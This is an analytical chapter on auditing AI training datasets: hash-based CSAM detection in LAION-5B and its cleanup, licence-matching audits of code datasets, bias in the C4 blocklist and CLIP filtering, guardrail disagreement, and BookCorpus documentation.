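In most of the audits described so far, someone looked at part of the data, if only to check a classifier's results. The law rarely allows this for child sexual abuse material. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023), viewing, searching for or possessing such images is a federal crime in the United States, and most institutions there can't lawfully open a suspect file to verify it. Auditors can instead compare a dataset with lists of images that authorised organisations have already examined. The technique works for any listed material, including source code released under particular licences.

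### Exact and perceptual hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. An organisation that is legally allowed to hold illegal images hashes each one and shares the hashes instead of the images. An auditor then hashes the images in a dataset and looks for matches. A match shows that the dataset contains a listed image, and nobody has to view the image again to establish this.

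An exact hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, depends on every byte of a file, so even the smallest edit produces an unrelated hash. The MD5 hash of "hello" begins 5d41402a, and that of "Hello" begins 8b1a9953. Accidental matches practically never happen. MD5 has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so comparing all 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B with a list of 16 million should produce about 3 × 10⁻²² accidental matches. But resizing, cropping or re-saving a listed image changes its hash, so the image no longer matches the list.

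A perceptual hash describes roughly what the picture looks like. *MONET*'s curators used a common type to find duplicates, and their appendix explains how it works:

1. Convert the image to greyscale and shrink it to 32 by 32 pixels.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of coarse and fine patterns.
3. Keep the 64 numbers for the coarsest patterns, and write 1 for each number above their median and 0 for each below.

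To compare two images, a program counts how many of the 64 bits differ. Compressed or resized copies usually differ in only a few. The curators found that flipped, cropped or recoloured copies can go undetected, and that unrelated pictures with a similar layout can differ by a single bit. For example, a bird and a coffee mug may match if each is a small object on a plain background.

At web scale, such false matches add up. Suppose an auditor used this hash to compare LAION-5B with a list of 16.2 million images and accepted up to four differing bits. There are 679,121 possible hashes within four bits of any given one. If hashes were spread evenly over all 2⁶⁴ values, the expected number of false matches would be

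5.85 × 10⁹ × 16.2 × 10⁶ × 679,121 / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 3,500

Real pictures cluster around common layouts, so the true number would be higher. This figure doesn't apply to PhotoDNA, the Microsoft service often used in child safety work, because it relies on a different perceptual hash. But PhotoDNA also makes occasional mistakes, and someone with legal authority has to confirm its matches.

### Thiel's audit of LAION-5B

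The Stanford finding of December 2023 about LAION-5B came from an audit of this kind by David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched where illegal images seemed most likely to be, rather than sampling at random. He combined perceptual hashes, exact hashes, searches for similar images and classifiers.

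In Hendrix's interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023), Thiel explained how these methods fit together. He chose web addresses partly by the dataset's own safety scores and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetched and hashed the images so that he did not have to download them. He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may lawfully view such material. He then searched for images similar to the confirmed matches and ran those through PhotoDNA too. To find images that might not be on any list, he used a classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn and sent its top results to C3P. He also compared exact hashes from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) with the dataset's existing hashes.

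Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, a summary of the report, states that the researchers did not view any abuse content. They reported the image addresses to NCMEC and C3P so that the images could be removed from the web.

The audit found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. The remaining 2,218 may also include real instances, because C3P confirmed matches "where possible" and could not have checked images that had already gone offline. The 1,008 confirmed cases are therefore a lower bound on the number the dataset linked to.

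The report calls its results a significant undercount. The lists of known images are incomplete, classifiers miss some images, and Thiel did not have the images that LAION had originally downloaded. About 30% of the links he checked were dead. If links to abuse images had died at the same rate, there would have been about 1,440 originally (1,008 live links / 0.7), and he expected their rate to be higher. Thiel told Hendrix his "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he had found, but did not specify which count he meant. That would be about 2,000 to 5,000 links if he meant the confirmed cases, or 6,500 to 16,000 if he meant the suspected ones.

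These numbers concern one dataset. Fortune (2023) points out that Thiel scanned only LAION-5B, so similar material may exist in other public datasets.

### Earlier warnings and the failure of the filter

LAION's leaders had known for years that their data might contain illegal links. In 2021 a researcher asked on LAION's public chat server how it dealt with such links. LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, replied that it had tried to remove them, "but there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media. His reply was franker about the filter's limits than the LAION-5B paper, and much franker than LAION's December 2023 statement, which calls the filters "rigorous".

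In August 2022, a user reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, which hosted a copy of the dataset. Seven months later, an engineer who had worked on LAION-5B replied that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April 2023.

Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, wrote that people had spent a lot of time and energy searching for such material without finding any. They had no access to hash lists and were legally barred from looking, so they probably had little chance of success, and their failure was weak evidence that the dataset was clean. Thiel's own first sample, which came from an outside tip, also produced no matches.

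Thiel attributes the filter's flaws to the curators' inexperience. People who share abuse images avoid some of the category words the curators gave CLIP. Other words express legal concepts, which a model trained on pictures and captions is unlikely to have learned. Thiel thinks a child safety organisation could have helped the curators remove "100% of all known samples" while they were assembling the dataset.

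The advice is sound, though 100% is too optimistic. Even perceptual hashes miss some altered copies, and the lists available when LAION was building the dataset would not have included material identified later. Thiel also recalled that PhotoDNA accepts five queries a second by default. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion images would take 37 years, and checking the 50 billion candidates from which LAION selected them would take more than 300. The curators would have had to ask for faster access or for lists of hashes that they could compare on their own computers.

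LAION later agreed with much of this. In 2024 it concluded that the best available filters were not reliable enough on their own, and it recommended that anyone assembling a web dataset obtain hash lists from expert organisations.

### LAION's withdrawal and complaint

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report. In its statement, LAION described the withdrawal as temporary. It also said, after talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, that European privacy law required abuse images to be deleted immediately.

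LAION later complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg, one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. Gizmodo reports that LAION acted after receiving an embargoed copy of the report. The complaint is reasonable, because security researchers usually warn an organisation privately so that it can fix a fault before the public hears of it. Thiel, who used to work in computer security, had begun the project in September, and LAION might have taken the dataset offline sooner if it had been warned earlier. But the person who tipped Thiel off had already failed to get anyone to act, and the slow response to the 2022 report does not suggest that private warnings worked well.

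### Testing the "upper bound"

Over the following months LAION compared the dataset with lists from C3P, Thiel and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images. It could do this without visiting any links because it already had exact hashes of the images. It had computed them in early 2023 so that users could tell if someone had replaced the image behind a link.

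| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Links matched in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Total reported by LAION | 16.2 million | 2,236 |

The three match counts add up to 2,861, which is 625 more than the total. LAION does not explain the difference, but links that matched more than one list would account for it.

LAION's "strict upper bound" of 2,236 covers only material that its partners knew about by July 2024. It isn't a strict limit even for known images, because LAION compared exact hashes and would have missed any image that a website had shrunk or re-saved.

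By LAION's own count, the partners' lists account for at most 1,147 (1,129 + 18) of the links. The other 1,089, nearly half of the total, matched only Thiel's list. Thiel used perceptual hashes and a classifier as well as exact hashes, so he could find altered copies and images that nobody had listed. He searched only part of the dataset this way, so nobody knows how many more links these methods would have found in the rest.

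The result also depended heavily on which organisation supplied the hashes. In December 2023 LAION was already working with the IWF, whose list matched 18 links. With that list alone, LAION would have found less than 1% of the links it eventually removed.

A method from ecology gives a rough idea of the total. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second group and see how many have marks. The fewer marked animals turn up, the larger the population must be. If the 625 surplus matches are links that the partners and Thiel both found, the estimate is

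1,147 × 1,714 / 625 ≈ 3,100 links

The method assumes that the two catches are independent. These weren't, since Thiel also worked with C3P, and such dependence usually makes the estimate too low. Thiel's list may also include unconfirmed suspected images, which would make the estimate too high. Even so, 3,100 is a more plausible total than 2,236, and it falls within Thiel's guess if the guess referred to confirmed cases.

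LAION also argues that 1,228 of the 2,236 links are very likely dead, because Thiel had confirmed only 1,008 live ones. This doesn't follow, because Thiel had not tested every link in the dataset and had more than 2,000 suspected cases without outside confirmation. A link that is dead today may have worked in 2022, when developers were downloading the images.

### The two editions of Re-LAION-5B

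Copies of the old dataset were still in circulation, so if only the matched links had been removed, anyone could have compared the two versions to get a list of links to abuse images. Thiel had initially hoped to clean the dataset but came to doubt, partly for this reason, that anyone could publish a safe correction. LAION solved the problem by also removing tens of millions of other links, so that the illegal ones are a tiny fraction of the difference. As a result, outsiders can't check the removal of particular links, though an organisation with its own hash list could.

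LAION released the result, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 in two editions. Both lack all the matched links, and they differ in what else LAION took out:

- The "research" edition drops pairs whose image has an NSFW score above 0.95 and whose text also triggers a keyword filter based on advice from child protection organisations. This removed about 65 million pairs, or 1.1%.
- The "research-safe" edition drops every pair with a score above 0.45. This removed about 176 million pairs, or 3.0%.

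The 0.95 threshold is meant to catch illegal images that are on no list. LAION says it chose this value because no match had scored lower. But according to its log for 20 February 2024, Thiel had supplied hashes for 92 detected samples below 0.95. These statements appear to conflict, though perhaps none of the 92 matched anything in LAION's own comparison. LAION does not say. If some did match, LAION would have removed them by hash anyway. But an unlisted image with a similarly low score would pass the research edition's extra filter. The research-safe edition would drop it if it scored above 0.45.

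The sizes also do not quite add up. Subtracting 176 million pairs from 5.85 billion leaves 5.67 billion, but LAION gives the total as 5.53 billion and does not explain the difference of about 150 million.

Thiel nevertheless commended LAION for significant improvements, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. LAION's claim about Re-LAION-5B is also better than its claim about the predecessor, because it is easier to test. "Free of links known to C3P and the IWF as of July 2024" specifies the lists and the date, so either organisation could test it. To test the 2022 claim that LAION had filtered out illegal content, an outsider would first have had to decide what counted as illegal and how to look for it.

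### MONET reuses the cleaned list

Later curators can use LAION's work without obtaining any hashes themselves. *MONET*, released in May 2026, is a dataset of 103.8 million images from nine sources, the largest of which is the English part of LAION-5B. Its curators kept a LAION image only if it also appeared in the research-safe edition of Re-LAION. This removed 1.29 million images from a pool of 121.1 million. Their three NSFW detectors then removed another 1.19 million.

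The curators applied the list only to images from LAION. Their second-largest source, COYO, also comes from Common Crawl and has 18.5 million images in the final dataset. The two sources can contain the same picture, so an image removed from the LAION part could have stayed in through COYO. The curators later found 1.94 million duplicates between their sources, which makes this a realistic possibility. The NSFW detectors covered the whole pool and would have caught many of these images, but checking COYO's web addresses and hashes against the links that LAION removed would have taken little extra work.

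*MONET*'s curators do not promise that the dataset is free of illegal material. They write that no filter can guarantee perfect coverage and ask developers to add their own safety checks.

A list from July 2024 works reasonably well for *MONET* because the dataset's LAION images all come from older crawls, although organisations may have identified some of those images since. The same list would be much less useful for a new crawl. Pandey reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, and no older list can contain them. Finding unlisted images requires a classifier, such as the one OpenAI (2026) documented in a model card on 16 November. Classifiers produce the false alarms described earlier, so they work best alongside hash lists.

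### Copied code in licence-filtered datasets

Matching can also test whether a dataset contains only permissively licensed code, as some curators have promised. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache, lets people reuse code in almost any product if they credit the author. These curators made the promise because strong copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), require anyone who distributes software built on the code to release that software under the same terms.

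In *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024) tested six public datasets in March 2024. They collected 35 million files in 32 programming languages from GitHub projects with strong copyleft licences, taking up to 10,000 projects per language. They computed a SHA-256 hash of each file and looked for the same hashes in the datasets. They also searched for the names of copyleft licences in the comment at the top of each dataset file, where programmers often put a licence notice.

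| Dataset | Promised only permissive code | Code files | Exact copies of files in copyleft projects | Copyleft licence named in opening comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | Yes | 262.7 million | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| RedPajama | Yes | 28.8 million | 5.5% | 0.05% |
| The Pile | No | 18.0 million | 22.8% | 4.6% |
| CodeParrot | No | 18.7 million | 14.3% | 15.2% |
| GitHub-Code | No | 115.1 million | 4.8% | 6.6% |
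| CodeClippy | No | 71.1 million | 11.2% | 4.0% |

The abstract reports 38 million exact copies and describes all six datasets as selected by licence. Only the curators of The Stack and RedPajama promised permissive code, and those two datasets account for 17.7 million of the copies. CodeParrot and GitHub-Code openly include copyleft code, so finding it there does not contradict their curators' stated criteria.

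The curators of The Stack, whose paper is *The Stack* (2022), used a program to predict one licence for each repository, the folder in which a project keeps its files. A copied file can defeat this filter as follows:

1. A programmer publishes a file in a project under the GPL.
2. Someone else copies the file into another project and gives that project an MIT licence, which they have no right to apply to the copied file.
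3. The filter reads the second project's licence, classifies the project as permissive and keeps everything in it.

The filter has then run as described, but the dataset contains a file that the curators wanted to exclude. Curators had reason to expect this, since *The Stack* notes that programmers commonly reuse and clone one another's repositories. The paper mentions this to explain the dataset's many duplicates, but the same copying also undermines the licence filter.

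An exact match doesn't prove that this happened. Permissive licences allow code to be used in copyleft projects, so the file may have started out under the MIT licence and been copied in the other direction. The owner may also have published it under both licences. Katzy and colleagues did not exclude short or trivial files, and all empty files have the same hash. They acknowledge that a match shows duplication, not a breach of licence. Exact matching also misses a copy if its indentation has been changed from four spaces to two. Their percentages are therefore lower bounds on copying, but they don't bound the amount of wrongly licensed code in either direction.

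Exact copies may not be a good measure of how well a licence filter worked, because the table shows a lower share of them in GitHub-Code, which had no such filter, than in either dataset that did. The opening comments are better evidence. They name a copyleft licence much less often in the two filtered datasets, so the filters evidently removed a good deal of copyleft code. Still, about two million files in The Stack name a copyleft licence in their first lines. A few may offer it as one of two options, but the curators probably meant to leave out most of the others, and a text search would have found them.

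Katzy and colleagues also report 11 million opening comments that discourage copying without naming a copyleft licence. That number is probably too high, because one of the phrases they searched for, "following conditions are met", is part of the standard text of the permissive BSD licence.

### Tracing files to their first project

Knowing which project had a file first helps show which way it was copied. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, used this approach on The Stack v2, the 2024 successor to The Stack. Unlike the first version, v2 accepts code with no stated licence as well as permissively licensed code.

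One audit of The Stack v2 used World of Code, an archive of nearly all public open-source projects, which holds more than 26 billion versions of files. The Stack v2 lists an exact hash for each of its 582.9 million unique files, so the audit could look the files up without downloading them. About 90.3 million had appeared in more than one project. For each of these, the audit treated the project with the earliest recorded date as the origin and compared that project's licence with the one in the dataset.

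In two thirds of cases, the origin was a different project from the one The Stack v2 names. The type of licence was usually the same. But 1,024,095 files that the dataset lists as permissive and 1,868,500 that it lists as having no licence came from projects with restrictive licences. Together they make up 0.5% of the dataset. Another 10.3 million files listed as permissive came from projects with no licence. The dataset's criteria allow such code, but it may worry a company that trains on it, because copyright law reserves all rights in it by default.

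This method can produce errors, because the earliest public copy of a file may not be the original if the code was first kept private, and because Jahanshahi and Mockus assume that each file has the same licence as its source project. The two audits also examined different versions of The Stack. Still, 0.5% is so far below the earlier audit's 6.1% that most of the earlier matches were probably permissive or trivial files that copyleft projects also contained.

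Later curators have tightened the rule somewhat. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text and code, drew on The Stack v2 and kept a repository only if every licence detected in it was open. This should exclude a project containing a GPL file with its notice intact, if the software detects the notice. A copy without a notice would still pass, because the check covers only the repository itself.

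Other researchers rely on these filters for reasons unrelated to copyright. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) measured how confident 18 language models were when completing code. To test them on unfamiliar code, the researchers chose GNU-licensed projects, reasoning that LLaMA's documentation ruled such projects out of its training data and that StarCoder 2 had trained on The Stack v2, which is described as excluding copyleft files. They knew they couldn't say the same for the other models. But even these two may have trained on copyleft code. The Stack v2 contains nearly three million files from restrictively licensed projects, and RedPajama, an attempt to recreate LLaMA's training data from its description, contains 1.6 million exact copies of files in copyleft projects. StarCoder 2's training files have published hashes, so comparing those with hashes of the test files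 would have been a safer check than trusting the licence.

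## Rerunning the filter to see what it keeps and removes

Most of the audits so far examined released datasets, so they could count what a filter missed but not what it removed by mistake. An auditor needs the unfiltered data and a description of the filter precise enough to rerun it to measure both. Comparing the data before and after filtering also shows what the filter selects for in practice, which may not be what its curator intended.

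### C4's blocklist

Google published the scripts that produce C4, but running them costs thousands of dollars. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) ran them on the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and released the results at three stages of filtering.

| Version | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filters | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
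| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters (C4) | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist accounts for the difference between the last two rows. A single listed word, such as "sex" or "porn", was enough to remove a whole page from C4. Google's stated aim was to remove offensive language, but the list's makers had written it to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words while people typed. In that setting, a false match only means that the user has to type a few more letters.

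By subtraction, the blocklist removed 30 million pages with 42 billion tokens, or 8% of the pages and 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. The filter therefore keeps short pages more often than long ones, which was not one of Google's aims.

Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The 31% is approximate because it comes from labelling whole clusters rather than individual pages. Google also meant to remove hateful and toxic text, so some of the other 69% may have been pages it intended to remove.

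The removal rates also varied greatly by dialect. A model assigned each page to a variety of English, using links between vocabulary and the demographics of the places where people tweet. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Because the model learned from tweets, it may also assign slang or explicit text by other writers to the first two groups, which would inflate their removal rates. African American English makes up 0.07% of C4. The 42% removal rate implies that it made up only about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied, so most of the shortage must come from Common Crawl, the earlier filters or the model's failure to recognise the dialect on web pages.

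Mentions of sexual orientation were more strongly associated with removal than mentions of other identities. Dodge and colleagues read a small sample of the removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the pages they read were therefore the kind the filter was meant to remove. The rest included discussions of same-sex marriage, a phrase that contains a word on the filter's list.

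C4's other filters have gaps too. Google wanted natural English, but the largest source, Google's patent site, includes machine translations, and fluent ones can pass a language detector. More than a tenth of the patents come from offices that require applications in another language, although people may have translated some of these.

All of this is consistent with Google's stated procedure. Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering web data with blocklists, partly because people can also be hateful or lewd without using any listed word.

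### RefinedWeb filters by address

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) cites the C4 audit as a reason to filter adult pages only by web address, not by the words on the page. The curators also avoided classifiers, except for detecting language, because these can remove too much text from minorities.

The filter first rejects any site on a blocklist originally intended for universities, which contains 4.6 million domains. It then rejects any page whose address contains one unmistakably pornographic word or at least two milder ones, such as "sex" or "webcam". Requiring two milder words lets a medical page with only one in its address pass this check.

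Penedo and colleagues tested the domain list on 832 million pages, and it matched 0.73% of them. They inspected every entry with more than 4,000 matches and removed a few harmless sites from the list, including popular blogging platforms. C4's blocklist had removed a share of pages ten times as large, though from pages that had already passed other filters.

Exempting the platforms keeps many ordinary blogs, but it also lets through pornographic blogs on those platforms if their addresses look innocent. New adult sites can pass until someone lists them. The filter is weaker still against other kinds of harm, since about 99% of the listed domains are adult sites and only 390 are included for hate or aggression. One of Mendu and colleagues' examples of a toxic page, a guide to vomiting quickly and quietly, is on a website about soundproofing, which no list of adult domains would include.

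Their measurements suggest that filtering pages by their words removes more toxic sexual pages than filtering by web address, but also removes more pages that merely discuss a harmful subject. FineWeb, whose curators also filtered by address, had more of both kinds of page than C4. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so the filters may explain only part of the difference.

RefinedWeb's datasheet says the dataset probably contains offensive text and estimates that it is about as toxic as The Pile, an older dataset. The curators promised to filter out adult sites, not hate speech, so hateful pages would not break their rules. The comparison with The Pile also can't show whether the URL filter worked, because it measures rudeness rather than sexual content and doesn't include a measurement from before filtering.

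Outsiders would struggle to rerun the filter. According to the datasheet, the filtering software is not available, and the curators did not keep the intermediate data from the final run. An auditor could write a new program from the detailed rules in the paper and run it on Common Crawl, but could not be sure that it matched the original.

### CLIP filtering in DataComp

DataComp is a competition in which researchers filter the same pool of image-text pairs, CommonPool, and compare the models they train on the filtered data. Its curators had already removed pairs from the pool that their NSFW detectors flagged. Their best baseline then used a CLIP score, as LAION had, to select pairs for their own training dataset, DataComp-1B.

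Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, reran the CLIP step. They scored all 12.8 million pairs in the "small" edition of CommonPool and kept the top 30%, or 3.84 million. With the version of CLIP they used, this meant a threshold of 0.243, while another version needs 0.281 to keep the same share. Because the threshold is set to keep a fixed share, the filter discards 70% of the pool however good or bad the captions are.

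For each group of pairs, Hong and colleagues calculated a pass rate, the share that passes the filter. Any group with a pass rate above 30% makes up more of the dataset after filtering than before. The shares in this table are calculated from their figures, and some are approximate.

| Group | Share before | Pass rate | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions in English | 35.5% | 48% | 57% |
| Images of one person, classed as male | 59% of such images | 29% | 62% |
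| Images of one person, classed as female | 41% of such images | 25% | 38% |
| Pairs from NSFW websites | 1.0% | 25% | 0.9% |

Pairs with English text had the highest pass rate, which is unsurprising because CLIP learned from English captions. The languages with the next highest pass rates were mostly Western European, such as Spanish, Dutch and French. Pairs from websites in non-Western countries also tended to have lower pass rates, sometimes even when the text was English.

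The researchers searched captions for the same identity terms that Dodge and colleagues had used. Captions with "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "homosexual" or "transgender" passed the filter much less often than those with other identity terms. This resembles the result for C4, although CLIP has no list of offensive words. Images of women in their sixties passed less often than images of men the same age, but images of boys and young men passed less often than images of girls and young women.

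Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases in which a group that is already underrepresented also has a lower pass rate, so that filtering widens the gap. If a dataset has *a* items from one group and *b* from another, with pass rates *r* and *s*, the ratio between the groups after filtering is

(*a* / *b*) × (*r* / *s*)

Before filtering, CommonPool had 1.42 images classed as male for every one classed as female. Images classed as male passed the filter about 1.15 times as often, so the ratio rose to about 1.64.

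A second method, which compared each face with a reference set of photographs, gave a smaller gap of 2.7 percentage points between the male and female pass rates. The margin of error was 2.3 points, so the gap, though modest, is probably real.

Race does not fit the pattern as well. By the second method, two thirds of the faces were closest to those of white people in the reference set, yet these images passed less often than those classed as Latino or Black, and more often only than those classed as Asian. The method relies on CLIP's representation of faces, so its classes reflect how CLIP groups people rather than their actual race. The differences also have several possible causes. For example, images of one group may come more often from websites with careful alt-text, in which case even an unbiased measure of caption quality would score them higher.

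Many of the websites with the highest pass rates are shops or stock photo agencies, which need accurate captions to sell their pictures. Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets, also has one of the highest pass rates. DataComp's curators chose the filter because it improved their models' results on tests such as image classification. They did not promise a representative dataset, but a reader might not guess from the term "high quality" that the filter favours pictures from commercial websites.

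### Explicit material that passed both filters

To see what the NSFW detectors had missed, Hong and colleagues looked up 100,000 random websites in a Cloudflare service that sorts sites by subject. These websites had supplied about 400,000 of the pairs. Sites in the NSFW category, which also covers extremism and violence, accounted for 4,104 pairs, and 1,038 of these also passed the CLIP filter. At the same rates, the full CommonPool would contain about 130 million such pairs before the CLIP filter and 33 million after it.

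A pair from such a site isn't necessarily explicit. The researchers read the 4,104 captions and found that 211 were sexually explicit, of which 11 passed the CLIP filter. Scaled up to the full dataset, that is about 6.8 million explicit captions in CommonPool and 350,000 after filtering. Five of the explicit captions contained words such as "teen" or "schoolgirl", and the researchers chose not to open the images.

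They give 95% ranges of 6.3 to 7.2 million before the CLIP step and 250,000 to 450,000 after it, but these extend only one standard error on either side, which corresponds to about 68% confidence. The correct 95% ranges would be about 5.8 to 7.7 million and 180,000 to 630,000. Even these may be too narrow, because the researchers sampled whole websites and one large site can supply many similar pairs. The counts also leave out explicit images, text in other languages and everything on sites outside the NSFW category, so the true totals are probably much higher.

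The CLIP filter removed 95% of the pairs with explicit captions that reached it, compared with 70% of all pairs. One possible reason is that the detectors had already removed most explicit images, so the remaining explicit captions were often paired with harmless pictures, such as logos, and scored badly as matches. If so, the CLIP filter would remove a much smaller share of the pairs in which both the caption and the image were explicit.

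These captions show that the dataset fell short of the curators' aim of removing explicit text. They don't show that anyone skipped a step, because any detector misses some cases. Hong and colleagues suggest removing every site that Cloudflare puts in its NSFW category. Like RefinedWeb's filter, this would take little compute and would miss explicit material on ordinary sites, but it could catch pairs that the content detectors had missed.

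### Four filters and three guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails on the same text. Guardrails are models that screen the inputs and outputs of an AI system in use. The researchers took English pages from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot and picked out sentences that mention gender or regional origin.

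Two of the filters are word lists: C4's blocklist and a list of slurs from Hatebase. The others are Dolma's toxicity classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. Developers have used or documented all four kinds of filter. An earlier survey, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), found eight filtering strategies in 55 technical reports. The guardrails are Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the research model MD-Judge.

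The systems often disagreed. C4's blocklist had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, and 0.25 with Llama-Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. Even among the guardrails, kappa ranged from 0.30 to 0.60. The filters also differed in how often they flagged sentences mentioning transgender people and cisgender people (those who are not transgender).

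| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often. The table supports this for the guardrails and C4's blocklist, but not for the other three filters. Similarly, C4's blocklist flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men, while Hatebase flagged 6.0% of each.

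The rates are so high because, by the researchers' description, they cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged. This makes it hard to compare groups. If three filters rarely flag sentences about a group, the fourth must have flagged nearly all of that group's sentences in the set. That may be why C4's blocklist flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans. The description can't be entirely right, though, because the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77%, and they would total at least 100% if every sentence had been flagged. To show that a filter removes too much text about a group, an auditor needs to know what share of all text about that group the filter removes. Dodge and colleagues measured this share for dialects.

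Two linguistics students on an internship also judged 500 of the sentences, saying whether they would remove each one and what harm might follow from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems gave different results, so these figures do not apply to flagged text in general. The students agreed on 85% of the sentences (kappa 0.46), but because they would remove so few, chance alone would produce about 72% agreement.

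The researchers grouped the students' reasons into categories, including these:

| Subject | Harm from keeping | Sentences | Harm from removing | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as goods | 41 | Makes sex workers less visible | 22 |
| Risk | Invites risky behaviour | 35 | Loses practical information | 76 |
| Politics | Slanted framing | 17 | Loses a political viewpoint | 54 |
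| Hate | Hate speech or discrimination | 14 | Loses first-person testimony | 16 |

One example of harm from keeping text is an advert for cannabis sweets, which none of the filters flagged and which a student thought might encourage drug use. An example of harm from removing text is a sentence about how doctors examine warts, which Dolma's classifier flagged even though people with warts could find it useful. The examples for sex work are harder to tell apart. Both are adverts, but the one for webcam performers illustrates a reason to remove text and the one for escorts in Hyderabad illustrates a reason to keep it. A curator would find it difficult to turn the students' judgements into a rule.

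Each guardrail also flagged as unsafe between 1.5% and 4.2% of the 257,210 sentences that passed every filter. Llama-Guard's flags were mostly for privacy and intellectual property, which none of the filters was designed to detect. MD-Judge flagged 2,948 sentences in its category for toxicity and representation, which is closer to the filters' purpose. But the students would have kept most of what the guardrails flagged, so a guardrail's flag is weak evidence that a filter missed something harmful.

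### Why a correctly applied filter can miss its aim

Curators usually describe their aims in terms of what a page means, such as removing offensive pages or keeping good writing. A program has to test something it can compute, such as the presence of a word, a web address or a score. If that feature is only loosely related to the aim, a filter that runs correctly will still remove good pages and keep bad ones. *Safety Pretraining* makes the same point about toxic text that remains after filtering by address or by word.

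*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested a quality filter on school newspapers and found that it favoured those from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and urban areas. The filter's scores did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary acclaim. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 93.6% of the code from a service that deliberately plants errors passed a public set of quality filters, compared with 95.0% of real code.

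Curators can overlook such failures because they tend to judge a filter by the models trained on its output. Penedo and colleagues compared datasets by training small models on each and testing them on six language tasks. A model trained on C4 scored 55.7% and one trained on RefinedWeb scored 56.2%, although the two datasets handle adult pages very differently. A curator can't learn from this kind of test whether the adult filter removed pornography or medical advice.

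Reading some of the removed pages can show whether a filter removes what its curators meant it to. Dodge and colleagues ask curators to document what they exclude as well as what they include. Reading even a few hundred random pages from C4's discards would have shown that many of them were not sexual.

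## Comparing the documentation with the data

Auditors can also start from a dataset's documentation and check each statement against the data. This only works if the statements are specific. The curators of many datasets published only a few sentences of documentation, or none, so other researchers have sometimes had to write it.

### A datasheet for BookCorpus

BookCorpus is a collection of self-published novels from the ebook site Smashwords. Researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT introduced it in 2015, in a paper on matching films to the books they were based on. OpenAI and Google later trained GPT and BERT on it, and by 2021 developers had used it in training more than 30 language models. The curators described it in one short paragraph and six summary statistics.

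Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, wrote a datasheet for the dataset because its curators had not written one. The dataset was no longer public, but they downloaded it through a security hole in the curators' website and reported the hole. The files contain 984,846,357 words in 74,004,228 sentences, exactly the totals the curators had published, so the files are probably the original version or very close to it.

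| The curators' description | The files |
|---|---|
| 11,038 books | 7,185 different books in 11,038 files |
| Only books of more than 20,000 words | 655 files with fewer than 20,000 words, and 98 empty files |
| Free books | Many notices forbidding redistribution |
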